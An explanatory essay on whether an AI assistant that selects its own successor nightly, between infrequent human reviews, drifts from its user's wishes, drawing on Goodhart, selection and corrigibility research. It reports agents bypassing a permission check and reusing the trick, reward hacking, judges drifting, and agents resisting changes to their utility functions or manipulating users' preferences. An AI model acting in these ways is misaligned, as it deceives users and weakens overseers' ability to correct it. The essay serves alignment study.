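# Can an AI That Chooses Its Own Successor Between Human Checkpoints Drift From What Its User Wants?

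## What it means for an AI to choose its successor between human checkpoints

A self-modifying AI is a system that can change its own weights (the numbers that training sets), instructions, memory or tools, and then keep running in the changed form. It needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep, and one natural rule is to keep whatever the user would like best. Because no user can inspect every change, the system has to estimate what the user would like, and a human checks the outcome only occasionally. One question in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act on people's wishes and values, is whether a system following this rule stays close to what its user wants or drifts away between human checks.

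Inherited errors are a harder problem than ordinary AI errors. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that find the same trick for bypassing a permission check. One produces an unsafe answer but doesn't save the trick. The other stores it as a reusable skill, earns a high task score with it and uses it again in later work. A model that trains on that work may learn the trick too.

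The most extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with no human driving each step. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI had not crossed this threshold by June 2026. The loop described below requires much less, and an assistant that edits its own instruction file overnight is already an example.

### A month in the loop

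Suppose an AI personal assistant handles mail, calendar and travel for a user called Ines. It rewrites itself every night, and on the first of each month Ines spends an hour reviewing the current version. Her review is a checkpoint, a point at which a human can correct, approve or reverse the system's changes. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) sketches a system of this general kind, a language model that emulates one user's values and preferences, updates itself in real time and asks the user for corrections.

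Each night the assistant reads the day's record (the drafts Ines edited, the invitations she declined, the replies she marked as good) and revises its estimate of what she wants. It then produces, say, eight modified versions of itself, called variants. One variant answers scheduling mail without asking her, another has a pruned memory, and a third has new weights that fit her edits more closely. A part of the system called the judge scores each variant by predicting how Ines would rate it. The assistant installs the top scorer as its successor, and the next night the successor runs the same procedure on itself. After thirty nights, the judge has scored 240 variants and the assistant has replaced itself thirty times, but Ines sees only one system.

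Gong and colleagues write a round of self-improvement as a chain of three steps: generate candidate updates, select one, apply it. For Ines's assistant, which always takes the highest score, the chain simplifies to

$$C_t = U_t(S_t, X_t), \qquad c_t^{\star} = \arg\max_{c \in C_t} J_t(c), \qquad S_{t+1} = F(S_t, c_t^{\star})$$

Here $S_t$ is the system on night $t$, including its memory, skills, tools and parameters, and $X_t$ is the experience it draws on. An updater $U_t$ turns these into the candidate set $C_t$. The judge $J_t$ scores each candidate $c$, and $F$ applies the highest-scoring candidate, $c_t^{\star}$, to produce the next system. The number of rounds between checkpoints is $n = 30$.

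Let $V(S)$ be how well a system $S$ serves Ines's actual preferences, meaning what she wants as distinct from any record, prediction or score of it. None of the three steps computes $V$. Her wishes affect the chain through $X_t$, as the updater and judge interpret it, and through whatever she does on nights 30, 60 and 90. Between those nights, $J_t$ stands in for her. Drift is a growing gap, over successive selections, between what the system pursues and what the user wants. The chain allows drift because an accepted update is not necessarily an improvement.

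### Whose preference picks the winner

The most preferred variant is the one ranked highest by the AI's own estimate of the user's preferences. That ranking can be a prediction of what Ines would pick if she saw all eight variants, which she can prove wrong by picking another, or it can express what the AI itself favours. Current models do have leanings of this sort. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that twenty leading models, when choosing between tasks they then had to perform, tended to avoid making ethical judgments and product recommendations. It describes many such leanings as hard to explain from training objectives. The study did not offer the models a choice of successors.

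*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the distinction. Its agents can rewrite their own utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each course of events. A "realistic" agent uses its current utility function to score the future, including everything its successor will do, while a "hedonistic" agent scores each later moment with whichever utility function it will have by then. Suppose a chess program finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. The paper proves that using the bug is optimal for the hedonistic agent. The realistic agent leaves the setting alone, because a successor that gets a utility of 1 for any move would play worse chess as judged by the agent's current utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had similarly proved that an agent that evaluates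 changes by its current utility function will not choose to alter that function.

Ines's assistant could start out realistic and still end up ranking variants by its own preferences instead of hers, without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the judge shares weights with the rest of the assistant, so that a variant with new weights also has a slightly different judge. On the first night $J_1$, which learned from Ines's ratings, picks a winner that contains $J_2$. On the second night $J_2$ picks the variant it predicts she would choose, but nobody has checked $J_2$'s predictions against her actual choices. The assistant keeps receiving new evidence about her, but each judge interprets it differently. By the thirtieth night the judge's output is still labeled "predicted rating", but the judge itself is the result of twenty-nine selections that Ines never saw.

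Keeping $J_1$ fixed blocks that route but has drawbacks. The reassuring theorem about realistic agents measures success by the initial utility function, and tacitly assumes that this function captures what people want. If it does not, Everitt and colleagues note, the agent will resist its designers' attempts to change it. A realistic agent whose utility function is supposed to improve with learning also has a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

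### Stated, revealed and considered preferences

"What Ines wants" can mean three different things. In January she told the assistant to keep her evenings free of work, which is a stated preference, or what she says she wants. Since then she has accepted seven of the ten calls that came in after eight o'clock. Those acceptances are revealed preferences, or what her choices imply she wants. Suppose she later reviews the log and is glad she took two calls about an emergency at a school she works for, but regrets the other five, which came from a client she finds hard to refuse. That judgment comes closest to a considered preference, or what she would want after careful thought with the relevant facts. A judge that follows her January instruction would block the school calls she is glad she took, while one that follows her acceptances would book more of the client calls she regrets.

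*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the first two kinds of evidence. In its experiment, 267 people made thirteen choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, and then made thirteen new choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices from a person's earlier choices and 71% from the written instructions. With only two earlier choices, it predicted as well as it did with the instructions. People did not hand the decision to the better-performing AI significantly more often than chance. The experiment covers only the inference step of the loop, and it measured accuracy against further choices, so neither figure shows much about how well an AI can infer considered preferences.

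Choices have limits of their own as evidence. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, that people rarely face some of the choices that matter most (emergencies, for instance), and that people choose things that harm them or come to want less because they have had little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the point with a click on a link, which need not benefit the person or reflect their values. The usual statistical fix is to treat people as noisy maximisers. In the model that Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe as the most common in machine learning, the probability of a choice $c$ is

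$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

where $U$ is the person's utility and $\beta$ sets how reliably they choose the best option, from pure chance at zero to perfection at infinity. Tan and colleagues object that human departures from the best choice are systematic, where this model has only noise. A judge built on it would read Ines's five regretted calls as five votes for evening work, and more data of the same kind would only make it surer.

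Considered preferences avoid this mistake but are hard to identify. Richard Arneson defines them, roughly, as the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, fully informed, calm and free of reasoning errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites his definition, adds that there seems to be no easy way to work out what those would be. Such preferences may not exist until someone asks. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people in new situations form preferences by reflecting, and seldom have them ready for a system to extract. Considered preferences are still the best available standard when Ines's words and conduct disagree, so a checkpoint is better used to get her to reflect than to collect another click.

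Whatever evidence the judge learns from, its score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the user's actual preferences. Proxies fail in two ways that are easily confused. Preference misspecification is an error or omission in how a system represents the user's preferences. Ellis and Huang imagine a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it. Reward hacking is scoring well on a proxy by means that do not serve what the proxy stands for. Gabriel describes an agent that was rewarded for points in the racing game CoastRunners and circled collecting them without ever finishing the race. If the assistant's records omit the time Ines spends undoing bad bookings, that is misspecification. If a variant then wins by writing warmer summaries of the same bad bookings,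 that is reward hacking, and it works because the records omit that time.

### Four sources of drift

**Selection exploits a fixed judge's errors.** Suppose the judge stays the same all month and overrates warm summaries. Each night, the variant that benefits most from this error has an advantage, and the next night's search starts from whichever variant wins. Gong and colleagues call this selection distortion. The assistant can drift even if the judge gets no worse, because the search keeps finding more of whatever the judge overrates.

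**The judge changes.** This is the route from $J_1$ to $J_{30}$ described above, which the same survey calls evaluator drift. If the system revises its judge using outputs that earlier judges selected, the judge's blind spots can become self-reinforcing. For example, if earlier judges prefer warm summaries, those summaries fill the record of successful work, and a judge revised using that record learns to treat warmth as a sign of quality.

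**Small errors accumulate.** A successor may summarise its predecessor's memory slightly wrongly, and later skills may rest on the summary. The closest formal treatment concerns slips in choosing a successor rather than in copying one. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider agents that discount the future by a factor $\gamma$ per step and can attain at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total value. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by at most $\epsilon$, the worst-case loss is $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ and stays there. If instead its choices can fall short of the best by $\epsilon$, the worst-case loss after $t$ steps is

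$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The possible loss grows because of discounting. A flaw that will do damage far in the future looks small enough today to slip through, but the damage has its full size when it arrives. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and one step per night, the attainable value is 10. The slightly wrong utility function loses at most 0.2 on any night. The slightly careless chooser can lose 0.01 on the first night, about 0.2 by the thirtieth, about 5 by the sixtieth, and everything by the sixty-seventh. The loss could therefore be 2% of the total at Ines's first checkpoint, which is easy to miss, and half of it at her second.

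These are worst cases for an agent that no human can correct, and the outcome would be different if a checkpoint caught the problem early. They also don't show that the fixed judge is safe, because the constant bound depends on the utility function being nearly right everywhere. A judge that learned from Ines's past ratings isn't guaranteed to be nearly right about variants unlike any she has rated.

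**The user's preferences change.** Ines may take up an evening course and want the assistant to keep those hours free. If it does, it has changed but not drifted, because a change the user would endorse doesn't count as drift. If it kept following the January instructions instead, it would no longer be doing what she wants.

The hard cases are those in which the AI helped change what the user wants. In *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on conflicts within a single person's wishes, a user asks an assistant for help to be more productive, and the assistant finds that the user would work more if they stopped caring about friends, family, sports and art. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives numbers for a similar case. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first exposure at −100, but that exposure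 changes him so that he rates each further one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Scoring everything by his original preferences avoids this, but it holds him to whatever he wanted at the start. If Bob was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one. The paper examines eight definitions of alignment for users who change, and each either rewards influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing.

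Ines's approval at the end of the month therefore cannot settle whether the assistant drifted, since the assistant may have influenced it. A better test is whether she would endorse both the change and how it came about if she knew the full story. This test again relies on considered preferences and their difficulties, and some cases will stay disputed.

The four sources call for different repairs, so it helps to tell them apart. Gong and colleagues suggest scoring the same candidates with different versions of the evaluator. Ines's assistant could store $J_1$ and have it score the variants from the thirtieth night. If $J_1$ and $J_{30}$ disagree about the winner, the judge has changed. If they agree and Ines still dislikes the result, she can try the assistant from the first night again. If she now dislikes that one too, her own preferences have probably shifted. If she prefers it, the more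 likely causes are an error both judges share or damage that built up along the way. These tests require the system to keep its old versions instead of overwriting them each night.

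## What the mathematics says about repeated selection by an imperfect score

Whether Ines's assistant drifts depends first on what happens when it repeatedly installs the top-scoring candidate and the judge makes mistakes. Simple models can be used to work this out fairly precisely. Most cover only the selection step and assume that the judge and the user's preferences don't change, though one also includes the checkpoints.

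Write $v_i$ for how much variant $i$ would really change the assistant's value to Ines, and $j_i$ for the change the judge predicts. Then

$$j_i = v_i + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the judge's error. Suppose the judge is unbiased, so that its overestimates and underestimates cancel on average for variants of any given quality. One might expect the winner's score to be right on average too, but it is too high.

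### Why the judge overrates the winner

A variant can win because it is good or because the judge's error happened to favour it, and most winners have had some help from error. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, gave the effect its name. A short argument proves it. Hold the true values fixed and let $w$ be the winner. Then

$$E[j_w] = E\left[\max_i j_i\right] \ \ge\ \max_i E[j_i] = \max_i v_i \ \ge\ E[v_w]$$

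If an unbiased judge scores several variants and the highest score wins, the winner's score is on average at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher whenever errors can change which variant wins. This is because the highest score is on average at least as high as any single variant's average score, which equals that variant's true value, and the winner's true value cannot exceed that of the best variant.

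Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose scores had errors of standard deviation 1. When the options are all equally good, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 on average. This excess falls to 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by 1 in true value, and to 0.21 when they differ by 2. These last two figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, since a simulation error had led the original paper to report 0.22 and 0.05. The excess is largest when the options are nearly equal, as variants that differ by one night's small edits often will be. Choosing the wrong variant then does little harm, but the scores make the assistant appear to be improving when it is barely changing.

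### An overrated winner can still be an improvement

As an illustration, suppose the assistant produces ten variants a round. Their true changes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread (standard deviation) 1. The judge's errors are independent of the true changes and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread $\sigma$. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54, so the winning score averages $1.54\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. This divides between true value and error in proportion to their variances:

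$$E[v_w] = \frac{1.54}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}, \qquad E[e_w] = \frac{1.54\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

| Error spread | True gain per round | Error per round | True gain after 30 rounds | Gain according to the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 0 | 46 | 46 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 33 | 65 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 4.38 | 15 | 146 |

With an error spread of 3, the scores show a total improvement of 146 units over a month, but the real improvement is only about 15. The winner is worse than the version it replaces on roughly three nights in ten, yet the assistant still ends almost every month better than it began. An imperfect proxy therefore doesn't imply harm, and a widening gap between score and value isn't evidence of it.

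The errors need not be independent of the true changes for this to hold. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the two vary together. If true value has variance $a$, error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, the share of a very high score that is true value approaches

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

When $c=0$, this gives the shares of one half and one tenth used in the last two rows of the table. The share turns negative only when $c < -a$, meaning the score was negatively correlated with true value from the start. So with normal distributions, there is no point at which a helpful judge becomes harmful.

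The illustration assumes that a typical variant is no worse than the current version, but random changes to a working system may well do more harm than good. If the average variant were worse by 1, a system selected by a judge with error spread 3 would get worse by about 0.51 a night, even though the winner's score would show a gain of almost 4.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the scores by Bayesian methods, which in this example means moving each score nine tenths of the way towards the average variant's true value. The ranking of the ten variants stays the same, because every score moves the same fraction of the way, but their comparison with the current version changes. On about 99 nights in 100, even the winner's adjusted score is below zero, so the assistant would do better to install nothing. The adjustment can also change the ranking if the judge is less reliable about some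 variants than others, such as those unlike anything Ines has rated.

### Rare, very large errors

Enormous errors are practically impossible under a normal distribution. To model a judge that occasionally makes them, suppose that one variant in a hundred triggers a flaw that adds 100 points to its score, and that the judge is otherwise exact. With ten variants a night, a variant that triggers the flaw wins about one night in ten, and the average true gain is 1.39. With a hundred variants, such a variant wins on 63% of nights, and the average true gain falls to 1.09. In this example, testing more variants each night makes the assistant improve more slowly, even though the average winning score rises from about 11 to about 64.

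Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the extreme version. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They call an error heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and independent of true value, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, they prove that

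$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[\,v \mid v+e \ge t\,] = E[v]$$

When the score's error has a heavy enough tail, demanding ever higher scores eventually yields variants whose true value is no better than average, because almost all of a very high score is error. But demanding higher scores raises true value without limit if the error's tail is light enough and true value is independent of the error and has no upper limit.

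Developers who train language models on a learned score usually add a penalty for diverging from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty is not a safeguard when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. A model can raise its average score by any amount, with almost no penalty, by very rarely producing an extremely high-scoring output and behaving normally otherwise.

Even so, errors that are independent of true value can't make winners worse, on average, than a random pick, because making a variant better with everything else held fixed can only help it win. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows a case where selection ends up no better than a random pick. When errors follow a power law (a common heavy-tailed distribution) and true value has an upper limit, the winners' average true value rises as selection gets stricter,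 then falls sharply to what it would have been with no selection.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained on human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. One scored 16,000 outputs of the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normal. A search for strings with abnormally high scores found none high enough to worry about. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. But other researchers found that true value fell when they optimised hard against small reward models, which light-tailed, independent errors would not cause. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happened because the errors are not independent of true value.

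### Errors that favour bad variants

Selection can go wrong even if the judge is unbiased at every level of quality, because its errors may be larger at some levels than at others. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the judge scores very good and very bad variants exactly but is noisy about mediocre ones. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre variants with lucky errors, and further selection keeps picking them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which extreme errors are more common for worse variants. Although the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, strict enough selection can make the expected true value arbitrarily low.

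El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a mechanism that could produce such errors, in which a recommender changes its user's tastes. The user comes to prefer whatever they have been shown, and the measure used to choose among 100,000 settings of the recommender underestimates how quickly this happens. Across the settings, measured and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. The best setting gives a true satisfaction of 56,539, but the setting with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, gives only 986. The paper describes the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling, but it does show that a measure can correlate well with true satisfaction across all candidates and still be highest for a very poor one.

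### When the judge leaves something out

A judge can also go wrong by ignoring something the user cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of attributes, each of which the user wants more of. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase together. The proxy counts only some of the attributes, and the system raises the proxy as far as it can.

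If an attribute omitted from the proxy is above its lowest possible level, the system can raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. So if the process settles, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

Whether this is a disaster depends on two further assumptions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility at least $u$ must be compact (closed and bounded). The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under these assumptions, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually brings the user's utility to or below any given level. They also prove that the compactness condition is necessary for a guarantee this general. Given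 some technical conditions, diminishing returns are enough to satisfy it, meaning that the benefit of an attribute per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

The theorem's conclusion is weaker where its assumptions fail. If Ines has blocked out her holidays in a calendar the assistant cannot edit, her rest can fall only so far, which limits her loss. The theorem also concerns where optimisation ends up, so the early steps can still be beneficial.

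As a second example, suppose the assistant divides ten hours of Ines's week between appointments, $x$, and empty time, $y$. Her true value is $\ln x + \ln y$, so each extra hour of either is worth less to her than the one before. The judge counts only appointments, and each round the winning variant moves one hour from $y$ to $x$.

| Round | Appointments $x$ | Empty hours $y$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
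| 0 | 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.18 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 7 | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |

The score rises by exactly 1 every round, including round 3, where the benefit turns to harm. An eighth round would leave no empty hours, and in this model the value would fall without limit.

### How often the human needs to look

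Suppose Ines reviews the assistant every three rounds. At her first review it is at its best, and she can keep it there by telling it to stop moving hours. If she instead approves it because things have improved, the value is back at 2.77 by her second review, clearly worse than at the first.

If she reviews every six rounds, she also finds 2.77 at her first review. She sees no change in overall value since the start, so she has no reason to intervene, and her empty hours run out two rounds later, long before the next review. If she reviews after seven rounds instead, she finds 2.20, an obvious loss. The later review gives a clearer warning only because the damage is greater.

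By round 6 her empty hours have fallen from eight to two, so she could catch the problem then by looking at the parts separately. She could also try a stored version from the middle of the period, because she would prefer the one from round 3 to both the first and the latest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a human who sees the whole state at regular intervals and can then give the system a new proxy or switch it off. They prove that if the system may do anything that raises the proxy, no interval is short enough to make it safe. In the worst case, the system destroys a great deal of something the user values for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

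The outlook improves if the system is efficient, meaning that it gives up omitted attributes only when this serves the counted ones. If the human then builds the proxy from the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources, any increase in the proxy within some neighbourhood of the current state also increases true utility. A system that moves at a speed of at most $\varepsilon$ and is reviewed every $\delta$ units of time can travel at most $\varepsilon\delta$ between reviews. As long as that distance keeps it inside the neighbourhood, every interval ends in an improvement, so doubling the assistant's speed means the human must halve the time between reviews to keep the same guarantee.

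The safe interval also depends on the system's current state. At the start of the illustration, an extra hour of appointments is worth about four times as much to Ines as an extra empty hour, so counting appointments is the right choice. Her value stays above its starting level through round 5. Suppose she reviews at that point, correctly sees that empty time has become scarcer, and tells the judge to count only empty time. Another five rounds would return her to two hours of appointments and eight empty hours and erase her gain. From round 5, the longest safe interval is three rounds. At five hours of each, no judge that counts only one of them can raise her value, and the guarantee no longer holds. An interval that was safe last month may therefore be too long this month, even if the assistant changes no faster.

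Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a procedure that guarantees the system reaches the user's optimum. At each review, the human picks the attributes that matter most and least at the margin, and the system trades these off while leaving all the others unchanged. The system therefore has to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed for it, which they describe as challenging to implement. The human has to know at every review how much each attribute matters, which is hard to do in the hour a month that Ines has.

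### Whether anyone can locate the turning point in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation of a score will start to do harm. They reason that people's true goal is too vague and dependent on context to write down as a formula. The error is the difference between the score and that goal, so the tail of its distribution is unknown too, and that tail largely determines whether further optimisation helps, does nothing or does harm. They conclude that harm is a plausible default and that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimise.

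They are right about the score taken by itself. The judge would never become harmful for a user who cared only about appointments, but that user would produce the same scores as Ines, so an analysis of the scores alone could not tell the two apart.

The argument is weaker where it moves from a goal that nobody can write down to an error that nobody can know. Ines can rate a variant without having a formula for her preferences. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show how to use such ratings. Let $r(u)$ be the average true value of candidates at the judge's percentile $u$. If the system takes the top scorer of $k$ candidates, its expected true value is

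$$f(k) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,k\,u^{k-1}\,du$$

Rating candidates from across the judge's ranking gives an estimate of $r(u)$, which can be used to calculate the best $k$ before running the search. In a synthetic test, the judge was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 responses. A softer selection rule tuned this way achieved about 10% more true reward than always taking the top scorer, starting from around 50 candidates.

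Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that $f(k)$ has at most one turning point, which would make the peak easy to find. The theorem holds if true value rises along the judge's ranking up to some point and then falls, but not for every kind of error. For the judge with a one-in-a-hundred flaw, the average true gain falls from 1.39 with ten variants to 1.09 with a hundred, then rises to about 1.50 with a thousand, because by then the judge is choosing the best of about ten variants that all trigger the flaw. A search for the peak could therefore stop at the wrong place.

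*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule that needs less information. The paper represents each way of behaving as a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward function as a direction. Optimising a proxy moves the system in the proxy's direction until it reaches a wall of the solid, then along the wall, possibly away from the true goal. The paper proves that if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$, optimisation can safely continue until the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour drops below $\sin\theta$ times the steepest possible rate. In the paper's experiments, this rule prevented every decline in the true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than $\theta$, the protection can fail completely.

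The same experiments are evidence against assuming that harm is the default. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points from small simulated environments. The rewards were randomly generated, so this figure is not an estimate for an AI assistant, but it shows that imperfect proxies often cause no decline in true reward.

Knowing the tail of the error distribution would not settle the matter either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors: if the score and the goal have correlation $\rho$, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, that threshold is roughly the top half, and lowering it to the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But in one of their cases, where the goal is also heavy-tailed, the rule gives a threshold of the top 1 in 256, while harm begins only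 around the top 1 in 4 million. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a case in which large errors tend to accompany low true value and a lighter error tail makes true value fall faster.

The remaining difficulty is getting enough ratings of the right variants. To have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-hundred flaw at least once, Ines would have to rate about 300 randomly chosen variants, which at ten a night is everything the assistant produces in a month. Her ratings also go out of date, because the variants on the thirtieth night descend from twenty-nine earlier winners and may not resemble those she rated on the first. She can estimate how much selection is safe among the current variants, but she has to repeat the estimate as they change. If she can't repeat it, there is a case for limiting the selection itself, as a quantilizer does by choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction instead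 of taking the highest scorer.

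## Whether an AI that aims to please its user would correct its own errors

A judge with a fixed flaw keeps selecting for that flaw, but an assistant that wanted to serve Ines well might look for the flaw and fix it. Each successor would then understand her a little better than the one before, and a month without review would be less risky than the mathematics of selection implies. Alignment researchers have argued over this possibility for years, mostly in essays, and the formal results cover only parts of it.

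### Why approximate knowledge might be enough

The standard argument comes from Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*. He calls an AI corrigible, in a broad sense, if it helps its user find and fix its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and keep control of it. Applied to Ines's assistant, his reasoning has five steps:

1. The assistant acts on her short-term preferences, which include a preference for being able to correct it. It turns off when she presses the button because that is what she prefers.
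2. Those particular preferences are easy to predict. An assistant can be wrong about which calls she wants and still know that she doesn't want it to lie to her.
3. Even with a rough picture of her preferences, the assistant knows that she would like the picture to get better rather than worse.
4. When it builds a successor, it therefore tries to build one that shares her preferences, where most agents would pass on their own preferences, distortions included.
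5. The successor starts closer to what she wants and does the same again.

Christiano calls the range of starting points from which this works a basin of attraction. He compares the series of systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble does no lasting harm, rather than someone on a balance beam. He says that the argument is not formal and that some small changes to a mind could still push it out of the basin. He adds that corrigibility learned from examples, like anything else a system learns, can fail in unfamiliar situations.

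Step 4 requires more than aiming at a high rating. Suppose the judge is wrongly certain that Ines wants the evening client calls. A variant that understood her better would decline them, so the judge would predict a poor rating and reject it. A variant that understands her better wins only if the judge allows for its own mistakes and gives credit for what the variant would find out. A judge that values her approval for its own sake is worse, because its ideal successor is one that is better at winning approval, if necessary by misleading her. Christiano proposes having the AI predict how she would feel about the action itself. If an action is meant to manipulate her, it should be easy to predict that she would object.

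Max Harms's version relies more on people. In *0. CAST*, Harms (2024) proposes training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal, and thinks making it one goal among several is probably a bad idea. An almost-corrigible AI doesn't protect itself from changes, so it should help its developers make it more corrigible. Christiano expects an improvement whenever the AI builds a successor, which Ines's assistant does every night, but Harms expects people to make the improvements, which Ines can do only at checkpoints.

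Harms has since accepted that the basin metaphor hides a serious difficulty. A system that behaves almost corrigibly might need an entirely different design to become more corrigible, and a change that large could easily land outside the basin. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Harms recorded in October 2025, reports that essentially no empirical work had followed up on the idea.

### Correction against new mistakes

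A simple recurrence shows what the two sides disagree about. Let $e_t$ be the gap between what the assistant pursues on round $t$ and what Ines wants:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + b$$

Here $a$ is the fraction of the existing error that reaches the next version, and $b$ is the new error each round adds. If $a$ is below 1, the error settles at $b/(1-a)$. If $a$ is 1 or more and $b$ is positive, it grows without limit. The table starts from an error of 0.1 and sets $b = 0.1$. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured $a$ or $b$ for a real assistant.

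| Round | $a = 0.8$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 2.10 | 3.57 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 3.10 | 7.08 |

Even the self-correcting assistant gets five times worse before it levels off, because it starts below its settling point of 0.5. Self-correction limits drift but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

The value of $a$ also determines how much error each checkpoint has to remove. Suppose Ines removes half of the error each month. With $a = 0.8$, the error then moves between about 0.25 and 0.5 indefinitely. With $a = 1.05$, it still grows from one month to the next. To keep the error bounded, she would have to remove more than 77% of it at each monthly review, or more than 29% at each weekly one.

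Nearly all of Christiano's premises concern $a$. He assumes that the assistant wants correction, knows that its picture of Ines is rough, and can recognise and repair its faults. The size of $b$ depends on how faithfully each rebuild carries over what the last version knew and how often new situations cause new misunderstandings. Christiano says less about these, though he expects the likely errors to be of a kind the system can correct. Even if he is right about $a$, the assistant will end up far from what Ines wants if $b$ is large.

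### Whether the wish for correction survives self-modification

If an upgrade weakens the assistant's wish for correction, later versions will repair less, and $a$ will rise. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers realistic agents, which judge the future by their current utility function. If such an agent starts out acting optimally, every version it installs will also act optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do.

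The paper contrasts this with an "ignorant" agent, which also uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if modifying itself would not change how it later acts. This agent is indifferent between keeping its code and rewriting it, so it may damage itself by accident. A judge that scores a variant on tomorrow's drafts, but ignores what that variant will later install, partly shares this flaw.

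Preserving a goal doesn't help if the goal is wrong. In the recurrence, a perfect realistic agent has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so it keeps whatever error it began with. Christiano's argument requires the assistant to preserve the aim of serving Ines, whatever she turns out to want, and to treat its current estimate of her wishes as open to revision.

The alignment researchers Steven Byrnes and Rohin Shah have disagreed about whether ordinary learning would cause an AI to lose its aim of pleasing its user. Byrnes imagines an AI that adopts its supervisor's attitudes. It learns how much she loves her best friend, starts to care about the friend too, and resolves to obey the supervisor unless she tries to hurt the friend. Its behaviour may never look any different, but it is no longer corrigible. Shah replies that any goal can drift in this way, that more intelligent agents should be better at keeping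 their goals stable, and that an intelligent agent with a 95% correct definition of corrigibility would help people reach the fully correct one.

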